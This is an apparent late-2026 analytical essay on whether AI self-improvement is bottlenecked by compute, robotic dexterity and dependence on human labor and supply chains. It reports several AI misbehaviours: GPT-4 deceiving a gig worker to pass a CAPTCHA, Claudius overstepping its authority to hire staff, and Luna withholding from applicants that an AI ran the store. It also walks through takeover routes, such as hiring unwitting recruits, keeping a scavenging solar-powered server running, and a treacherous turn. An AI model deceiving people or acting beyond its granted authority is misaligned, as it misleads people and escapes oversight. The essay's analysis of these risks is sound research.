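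In an alternative version, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their research money on computing, as one would expect if they couldn't replace large experiments with more researchers. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

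The two versions differ on whether researchers need more experiments or larger ones. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, cheaper computing lets them run more, and the first version is closer to the truth. If ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, researchers need bigger experiments every year. More efficient algorithms don't solve this problem, because they improve the experiments and the leading models in the same proportion.

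The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledged that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

Other inputs could run short too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also considers human labor, the computing power that runs AI researchers, and the computing power that trains the next model. None of these is fixed now. You found that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, so for now a bottleneck would make progress depend on the supply of chips but wouldn't stop it.

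### Has AI sped up research at Anthropic?

The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

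The public part of this estimate relies on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was.

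In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, calculated how much extra labor it would take to double the pace of progress. Suppose half of the original pace came from better software and half from growth in training computing. If computing keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labor and experimental computing matter equally for software, as in the middle column of the table above, that takes nine times the labor. Cotra put the figure at perhaps ten times, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

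If Cotra's assumptions are roughly right, ten times the labor produced only twice the progress. Those are steeply diminishing returns, much as Chollet and Thorstad would have expected, but AI labor grew fast enough that progress still accelerated.

More computing power for experiments may also have contributed to the acceleration, since a company has a reason to give researchers more of it when AI makes them more productive. METR was confident that faster growth in computing for training did not cause the acceleration, but computing for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. Quadrupling labor alone makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both makes it four times as fast. After accounting for growth in research computing,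 Tadepalli concluded that AI contributed less than half of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic could not have achieved most of the speed-up just by running more copies of Claude on its existing chips.

A single invention can also speed up AI progress without AI contributing to the research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR also thought that causes other than AI's own contributions probably played a part in the faster progress of late 2025.

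Even if AI caused the entire speed-up, a doubling would not show that λ/β is above 1. In the earlier example, a sudden supply of AI researchers made progress ten times as fast with a ratio of only 0.67. Evidence of a self-sustaining loop would be a pace that kept rising as the models improved, by more than growth in computing could explain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is probably the assessment's most important finding about diminishing returns, but outsiders can't check it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers move faster.

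*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, says that public information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

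This figure measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. If people led as much research as before and Claude's came on top of it, the total would be only 1.35 times as large. A tenfold gain in labor would therefore have to come mostly from Claude's help with work that people led. The figure also doesn't measure how important each piece of work was. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

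The work that still needs people could limit the whole research process. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do. Better AI helps by doing more research with the same computing power and by reducing the share of tasks that need people. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments. Anthropic has already run into a human bottleneck of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of the company's code, people could not review it fast enough.

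### Can AI get more out of each experiment?

A shortage of computing power would matter less if AI could learn more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this with eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI wrote the code in every run. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 human experts the same coding assistant and limits, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

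If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, its multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

In the formula for research output, this skill acts like extra computing power. With an elasticity of 0.5, making every experiment 2.3 times as informative would raise the ceiling on output from 2 to 4.6. If the multiplier kept growing, the ceiling would keep rising, and a company might escape the bottleneck without buying more chips. This answers the computing objection better than the number of AI researchers does, because it works even when labor can't easily replace experiments.

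More thinking may also directly reduce the number of experiments needed. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think much longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient, although the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes the possibility of no effect. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. The accuracy of the best predictions was about halfway between that of simply guessing the previous score and the limit set by random variation. A researcher who can predict a result has less need to run the experiment, so this is a small test of Kelly's argument, in a field where experiments are cheap.

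Models' final scores improved much more slowly than their efficiency in reaching a good solution. Relative to the experts' scores, the models' final scores doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models also seldom repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was luck, whereas the strongest experts allowed for luck from the start.

The models also didn't invent anything fundamentally new. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component missing from the existing literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The experts' submissions had no new components either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little time and computing power to invent one. The results look more like the many small innovations Hanson describes than a few deep insights, but small innovations can still add up quickly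 when AI produces them.

The problems were easier than real AI research in ways that matter for the bottleneck argument. Most importantly, each had a clear score that researchers could usually compute in under ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of which problems to work on, and it can't show whether lessons learned on a single chip hold for the largest models, which is the question Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on.

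Jaffe and Sherburn worked out what their result would mean for self-sustaining progress if it did carry over. Cunningham and colleagues had calculated that progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the ECI raises research effort by about 15%, and had estimated the actual effect at about 9%. They had not included the benefit of choosing better experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn added it, they found that progress would be self-sustaining across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues considered plausible for the benefit of better researchers. But this assumes that AI directs every experiment and that no research money goes to people. If people still receive a third of the money, progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

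## Moravec's paradox and physical skill

An AI that excelled at AI research would still need to act in the physical world, where machines have always been clumsy. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Rodney Brooks and others made the same observation in the 1980s, and it became known as Moravec's paradox.

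*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers found that physical skill was harder to program than reasoning. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected their programs to cameras and robot arms. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a robot that could find and move the pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

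Moravec explained the paradox through evolution. Human ancestors depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so human brains do both extremely well, and people don't notice how hard they are. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it, so machines can match them more easily. Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

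Moravec expected the gap to close, and he never offered it as a reason for calm. *Mind Children* opens with his belief that robots with human intelligence "will be common within fifty years", as Kirkus Reviews noted at the time. In the 1991 essay, he predicted that robots would learn from experience in the 2010s, simulate their surroundings in the 2020s, and reason in the 2030s. After 2050, he thought, their successors could replace people in every essential task, including running companies and doing research.

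### How the paradox became an objection

Brooks drew a more comforting conclusion in his 2014 Robohub essay. He wrote that a malevolent AI would need dexterous hands or other tools that could "out manipulate people". He thought building these would be harder than landing a winged aircraft on a tree branch, which engineers had only recently managed after more than a century of flight. He expected the work to take thousands of scientists and engineers, and most likely centuries.

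The argument that clumsiness will keep a very intelligent AI from being dangerous needs four premises, and Moravec's observation is only the first:

1. Machines find physical skill much harder than reasoning.
2. An AI cannot gain dangerous power without physical skill of its own.
3. People will not do the physical work for it.
4. The difficulty will last long after AI surpasses people at reasoning.

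The claim that power requires a body is doubtful. Banks, armies and power companies all rely on computers, and breaking into a computer doesn't require a body. Brooks's own phrase "or other tools" weakens the claim further, since a drone can do a lot of damage without hands. Physical skill matters more if a machine has to operate without people, because it would need to replace failed chips and repair power lines itself. The third premise, about people doing the work, is also doubtful, since software companies already pay people to run errands for machines.

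Whether the difficulty will last depends partly on AI itself. Under Moravec's paradox, machines acquire reasoning before physical skill. If they become excellent researchers while robots are still clumsy, they can work on robotics. Brooks's estimate of centuries assumed that human scientists and engineers would do that work.

### Why physical skill is hard for machines

Moravec thought that the main obstacle was computing power. In 1974 he estimated that matching the brain would take about one trillion operations a second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he put the figure at 100 trillion and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2030. The fastest consumer graphics cards already reach it, although they cost more than $1,000. Robots are still not close to human ability, which suggests that computing power isn't the only obstacle. It may still be part of the problem, because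 a robot has to choose its movements quickly, which favors small models. One of the best robot models of 2026, π0.7, has about five billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language models.

The evolutionary explanation implies that the oldest skills will be the hardest to reproduce, but it gives no estimate of how long that will take. Vision is a large counterexample. It is one of the oldest animal skills, yet computers became much better at recognizing objects around 2012, when researchers began training large neural networks on graphics chips. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points this out in Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* and adds that most of the scientific ideas behind the breakthrough already existed when Moravec published his book. He therefore regards the difficulty of robotics as "false comfort", since a similar breakthrough could come at any time.

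Narayanan also doubts that the paradox is real. Nobody has tested it, and a fair test would need a representative sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright a picture is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers seldom discuss either kind, because the easy ones are boring and the hard ones seem hopeless. If there were 100 tasks of each of these kinds, 100 that were easy only for people, and 100 that were easy only for computers, difficulty for people and difficulty for computers would be uncorrelated across all 400. Among just the 200 that researchers usually discuss, the correlation would be perfectly negative.

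If Narayanan is right, the paradox can't be used to predict which abilities AI will gain next. But the objection to AI risk can still hold without a general law about tasks, as long as a few important abilities, such as handling unfamiliar objects, stay hard. Researchers' choice of topics doesn't explain why robots drop things.

A shortage of training data could explain the clumsiness better. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but no comparable archive of hand movements exists. Instead, a person often steers a robot through a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. Three hundred recordings of a 30-second task add up to only two and a half hours of experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of the start-up Physical Intelligence take a similar view. They blame an "intelligence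 bottleneck", not hardware, and expect large models trained on varied data to remove it. If they are right, the gap could close within years, and faster once deployed robots produce their own data.

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong data. Tesla and the robot maker Figure are training their robots on videos of people at work, which leave out the forces involved. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. In a Swedish experiment that Brooks describes, a woman picked up a match and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Speech recognition, image recognition and language models all benefited from existing technology for recording and transmitting sound, pictures and writing, but nobody has developed anything similar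 for touch.

Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing. Most learn which movement to make given what their sensors currently detect, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. If he is right, the gap will last until somebody invents better sensors, hands and training methods. He expects it to take more than ten years for anyone to profitably deploy humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity.

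The woman with numb fingertips did light the match. She had a lifetime of practice with normal hands and could still feel forces elsewhere in them, but the experiment suggests that a good controller can make up for a lot of missing sensation. Remote control is a more direct test. If a person can do a job by steering a robot that fails at the same job on its own, the robot's hardware is good enough and its software is the problem. For years, surgeons have stitched tissue with remote-controlled instruments that gave them little or no sense of touch. Brooks has a stronger case for jobs that people do by feel, such as finding a key in a pocket, and for factory work, where nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough.

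Mistakes are also harder to undo in the physical world. An AI can discard a thousand wrong proofs, but a robot can't undo dropping a glass. Longer tasks are also more likely to fail. If a task has 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes only 36% of the time. To finish 99% of the time, it needs to get each step right about 99.95% of the time, unless it can notice and correct its own mistakes. If reliability is the main obstacle, impressive demonstrations should come many years before dependable robots, and robots should spread to one kind of setting at a time.

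### What robots could do in 2026

Physical Intelligence's models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In April 2025 the company released π0.5, which could clean kitchens and tidy bedrooms in homes it had never encountered. It succeeded roughly 50% to 80% of the time, depending on the task, according to TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025). The company called the model "far from perfect".

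The company's robots have since started doing paid work. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot at a cleaning business ran without help 92% of the time, and that another robot packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. At 92% autonomy, a robot needs a person for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour day, so one person could look after at most a dozen robots, and only if no two needed help at once. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence added a form of memory that lets its models carry out tasks lasting more than ten minutes.

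The next model, π0.7, showed early signs of combining skills it had learned separately, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. It still could not make toast when simply told to, though it usually managed if someone talked it through each step. In an early experiment with an air fryer, its success rate rose from 5% to 95% after the researchers spent half an hour improving their instructions, BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* reports. The robot's hands and sensors hadn't changed, so hardware had not held it back. A language model could probably write such instructions too.

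Companies choose which results to publish, and other researchers have found these models much less reliable. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5 on tasks from its training and on new ones. Among the tasks it had trained on, π0.5 took meat off a grill every time but never succeeded in placing cups. On new tasks, its average success rate was about 24%. *Foresight* (2026) is about software that detects robot failures, so there was little reason to pick flattering examples. On real robot arms, success rates ranged from 8% for a precise task with Lego to 65% for arranging objects, a task on which π0.5 succeeded only 22% of the time.

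*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports better results for a newer model. The robot succeeded at 92.5% of short, familiar tasks and scored 82.5% on longer ones with unfamiliar objects, counting partial credit for completed steps. But the researchers were testing their own model, with ten attempts per task. Nine successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

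Simulated tests allow many more attempts. *RoboDojo* (2026), for example, has 42 tasks with 50 attempts at each, and measures both partial progress and complete success. That distinction matters a great deal in *X2Real* (2026), which compares four general-purpose models, including its makers' own. All four did worse in unfamiliar conditions. When they tried to plug in a charger or fasten a screw, they often completed the early steps but almost never finished, so watching only the first minute would give much too favorable an impression.

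*PyRUA-REAL* (November 2026) bears on whether AI can itself shorten the gap. Programs control its robot, and the researchers measured success before and after AI improved them, in simulated layouts that were not used to choose the original programs.

| Simulated task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Pour liquid into a cup | 59.1% | 100% |
| Stack bowls | 0% | 86.4% |
| Fasten screws | 9.1% | 81.8% |
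| Fold clothes | 40.9% | 59.1% |
| Plug in a charger | 11.4% | 22.7% |
| Insert a key | 0% | 18.2% |
| Store a laptop and headphones | 0% | 0% |

Some of these gains are very large, and they suggest that skill at programming can turn into physical skill. That counts against the premise that physical tasks will stay hard for AI long after it surpasses people at reasoning. Inserting keys and chargers, which people do partly by feel, was still hard, as Brooks would expect. The simulator also gave the programs exact distances to objects, which real cameras measure less reliably.

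### Brooks's forecasts

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has graded them in public every year since, which few others in this debate have done. In 2025 he added a prediction that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, complained that the humanoid robots of late 2025 had batteries that lasted minutes instead of hours and could not get up after a fall. Companies showed videos of robots working on their own, but in live demonstrations a person controlled them remotely, and the companies planned to use remote operators in customers' homes too. Brooks has a financial interest in the matter, since his company Robust.AI makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors. But the heads of several humanoid companies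 told the Wall Street Journal much the same thing in December 2025.

In mid-2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that no laboratory had yet shown a robot that could get around just about any American home. This is compatible with Physical Intelligence's results, because Brooks's standard includes steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture, and π0.5 ran on wheeled robots. He also saw no prospect before 2028 of a robot that could help an elderly person out of bed and onto the toilet, or carry a package from a van into a house.

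Most of these predictions say "no earlier than" some date, so they can only fail if something happens before then. A forecaster who had said "not before 2100" about everything would have a perfect score so far. Brooks took more of a risk, because in 2018 many companies were promising results within a few years, and he turned out to be too optimistic on several points. His forecast about "pathetic" dexterity is a weaker test, because he allows that robots' hands may improve markedly by 2036 and still be "pathetic".

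The strongest challenge to his essay on dexterity came quickly. In September 2025 Brooks cited a list of fifteen tasks for a "humanoid robot Olympics" by his colleague Benjie Holson, all of which an eight-year-old can do. They include hanging up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. That December, in a post called *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, Physical Intelligence announced that it had solved "a series of very difficult manipulation challenge tasks". Tasks that had looked years away had taken three months. But the company had given its model extra training for them, which doesn't answer Brooks's objection that robot hands can learn one task for a video but do badly at others.

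Brooks's own dates are also much sooner than the "centuries" he wrote of in 2014. His 2018 list predicts that dexterous robot hands will be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040. Physical Intelligence wants robots to be 98% to 99% reliable before it sells them to consumers, and TBPN Digest reports that it called 15 years a realistic timeline. An optimistic company and a skeptic thus both seem to expect useful robot hands by around 2040, so clumsiness would be an obstacle for perhaps fifteen more years. Brooks might still consider dangerous AI remote, but mostly for reasons other than dexterity, since he expects no robot to understand people as well as a six-year-old does until after 2050.

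### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the most advanced robots that work among the public. Moravec reported in *Rise of the Robots* (1999) that experimental vehicles had already covered thousands of kilometers of highway. Waymo, Google's sister company, started testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. By November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week with nobody in the driver's seat. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that in Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The figure depends on how well Waymo matched the human drivers to its own routes, but luck can't explain much of the difference over that distance.

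Waymo's cars still have trouble with unusual situations. In November 2026, several drove into a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide, its second such pause that year. It continued to offer rides on city streets. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops.

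The cars also get a lot of human help. Brooks counts three crews: agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who give a car instructions when its software can't handle a situation, and gig workers paid about $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. When a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

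Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs one minute of human help every ten hours. Two people can handle that. If a blackout makes every car ask at once, the same two people need more than eight hours to answer them all. Waymo responded to this problem by changing its software so that its cars would ask for help less often in a power failure. Such fixes reduce the need for people only for problems that someone has already noticed.

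Driving therefore shows that AI is slowly overcoming the physical limit. Self-driving cars now appear to be safer than human drivers in ordinary traffic, and most of the remaining problems are rare events and chores. Getting from highway experiments to half a million rides a week took almost three decades, and Waymo's goal for 2026 was only ten major American cities. Narayanan would attribute part of that delay to the time any new technology takes to spread, regardless of its difficulty.

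Capable robot hands could take longer to develop than driverless cars, because a car mostly has to avoid touching things, and cars had reliable steering and brakes long before computers could drive them. But much of the work on driverless cars came before modern machine learning, and nearly all of it came before AI could do research. Robotics now has both, which should make its progress faster than it was in driving. So far, they have improved results in simulations more clearly than the success rates of real robots.

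Waymo's reliance on human helpers matters more to the risk argument than its number of rides. The cars can depend on people because those people want the cars to succeed. An AI acting against its operators' wishes couldn't ask them to rescue a stuck robot, so it would need either other people willing to help or robots much more reliable than any that exist in 2026.

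## Dependence on human labor and supply chains

All AI systems need people to make chips, generate electricity, move materials and repair whatever breaks. Waymo's cars also need people to rescue them and sometimes to close their doors. The journalist Timothy B. Lee based an objection on this dependence in an August 2014 article for Vox, partly in reply to Bostrom. According to a summary in Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014), Lee argued that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repair, and probably always will.

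Lee allowed that engineers might build robots to look after the machines, but thought this led to an infinite regress, because the robots would be fantastically complex and would need still more robots to look after them. The regress isn't really infinite, since robots could repair each other, as doctors treat other doctors. But as a group, the robots would have to make and repair everything they depend on. No group of machines does this yet, though the human economy does, and so does a living cell, which Lee described as evolution's solution to the problem.

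The objection combines three claims that need separate answers:

1. An AI cannot act in the physical world without people.
2. An AI cannot survive without people.
3. An AI cannot replace people quickly.

If an AI couldn't act without people, they could prevent physical harm by refusing to help it. If it could act without people but needed them to survive, it would have a reason not to kill everyone, but it could still take power and make people work for it. If it could replace people only slowly, they would keep some leverage until it had replaced them.

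### Getting people to do the work

An AI without robots can still hire people for physical work. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, began to explore this in 2025 by having an AI run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. A version of Claude nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It could message Andon Labs to have someone fill the refrigerator for an hourly fee.

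Claudius lost money. It did not take up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. At one point it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

For the second phase, the companies used newer models, gave Claudius better software for tracking customers and costs, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared and that the business expanded to New York and London. People still had to deliver the goods, stock the shelves and get Claudius out of bad deals. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to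 hire anyone and the wage was below the California minimum. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal also tested the system and manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*.

In 2026, Andon Labs went much further, leasing a shop in San Francisco and giving a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit, as Stan (2026) describes in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna found painters, chose the stock and hired staff. It interviewed applicants by video for 5 to 15 minutes and made offers to about half of them, according to RetailWire. Luna didn't mention in the job listing that an AI ran the store, reasoning that disclosing this would "likely deter good applicants". It did tell applicants who asked, Good Morning America reports.

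Luna was a poor manager. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look the policy up. The store had not made a profit by August. Workers also supplied knowledge of their surroundings as well as physical labor. Mona, an AI that managed a café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

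These businesses also relied on a company's support. According to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Andon Labs formally employs the San Francisco store's workers and guarantees their pay. An AI acting without its developer's approval would have to find another employer of record or pay people informally.

A start-up called RentAHuman offers one way to do that. AI agents can use its website to offer people paid physical tasks. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but Semafor put the number of job ads at just over 11,000, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention noticed beer was running low and paid someone to bring more. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 job offers and found that 99 had come through channels meant for software.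 The rest probably came from people using the website, and even the software may have been following someone's detailed instructions. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, describes the site's success as symbolic for now.

The claim that an AI can't act without people is close to true but offers little protection, because people will do what an AI asks if it pays them, and may do so if it lies to them. In a test OpenAI reported in 2023, GPT-4 told a gig worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots.

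Lee replied to this too, arguing that any plausible plan for taking over the world would need thousands of people to cooperate, and that a computer would be no better than a human scientist at recruiting them for an evil plot. But the recruits don't have to know about the plot. Suppose an AI hires 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of noticing something wrong and reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is about 0.004%. If each person's chance is only 0.1%, that rises to 37%. Lee's argument is strong for jobs that look suspicious but much weaker for ordinary-looking ones, which are the kind that agents have offered so far.

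An AI may not need to recruit anyone secretly, because people already spend their working lives building data centers, making chips and expanding power supplies for AI. An article in Live Science makes this point and argues that a superintelligence would have no reason to get rid of them. Their usefulness might keep people alive, but it wouldn't prevent an AI from taking control.

### How long could AI run without people?

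A data center depends on a long supply chain. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and prints circuits with ultraviolet light, which it produces by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make most of the leading AI chips. Three companies in South Korea and the United States make nearly all the fast memory used with those chips. The data center also needs cooling equipment, fiber-optic cables and large transformers, which can take years to arrive.

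Demand has outgrown parts of this supply chain. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity, according to a forecast by the market researcher IDC that Android Authority reported in December 2026. IDC expects phone and PC shipments to fall in 2026 and 2027 as a result. If IDC is right, memory makers can't expand quickly even for rich customers, and an AI trying to expand its own computing power would face the same delays.

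Governments can also cut off a developer's supply of computing power. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licenses for advanced chips in overseas data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this overseas computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times. The loss would delay Moonshot's next model but wouldn't shut down the ones it has already released, which anyone can download and run.

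Existing chips would last a fairly long time without new supplies. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had permanently disabled a chip, about 9% would fail each year, and around 40% would still work after ten years without repairs. The real decline would probably be faster, because one broken pump or power supply can stop many working chips.

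Electricity would run out much sooner. Backup generators often have fuel for only a day or two, and the grid would probably fail within days or weeks if nobody operated the power plants or delivered their fuel. But a single server with eight of those Nvidia chips draws only about 10 kilowatts, which 50 kilowatts of solar panels and a large battery could supply in a sunny place. Some people who worry about AI risk argue that an AI with one such server and a couple of capable robots could scavenge more chips and panels to expand. Today's AI industry could not keep running without people, but a small part of it might last for years if robots were good enough to maintain it.

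AI Impacts also argues that dexterous hands would not be enough for an AI, since most people have them but would take a long time to learn chipmaking or grid repair. An AI could practice before it turned on people, but they would notice it running a chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. This safeguard works only if people don't give the AI that practice themselves. Chipmakers and electric utilities have commercial reasons to automate their work, and an AI that already ran their factories and grids would not need to practice in secret.

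Dependence on people restrains an AI only if it understands that dependence and cares about the long term. An AI that overestimated its abilities, or that needed only a week to achieve its goal, could cause a catastrophe that destroyed it too. An AI that planned further ahead could cooperate until it no longer needed people, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. For that reason, one reader of the newsletter Understanding AI proposed banning robots that can do the physical jobs only people can do now, to "make sure the computers still need us to maintain them". The newsletter had pointed out that few if any robots could repair power lines or replace failing servers.

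### Molecular manufacturing

The fastest proposed way to replace the human supply chain is molecular manufacturing, which would build products by placing molecules precisely. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized it in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he described machines called assemblers that would guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in position. The Singularity Institute's scenario of proteins ordered by email relies on a similar idea.

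A single molecular assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make 12 grams of diamond. But an assembler made of a billion atoms could copy itself in a second. If the copies also copied themselves, and had enough energy and raw materials, there would be more than a billion billion assemblers after a minute. An AI with such machines could make its own chips and solar panels without ASML, TSMC or anyone else.

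In his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that the nanobots Eric Drexler envisioned were impossible and would "never" appear. He and Drexler debated this in four letters in 2003, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

Smalley first argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit, because they would be made of atoms themselves, and that the atoms they moved would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his assemblers would move whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbors, and that ribosomes, which make the proteins in living cells, don't need fingers either. Smalley answered that bigger building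 blocks contain more atoms and would need even more fingers.

Drexler was right that precise construction doesn't require a finger for each atom, since ribosomes build proteins without them. The tendency of atoms to stick to a tool doesn't always prevent precise placement either. In 2008 researchers in Japan reported in *Science* that they had used a microscope tip to swap individual tin and silicon atoms on a surface at room temperature.

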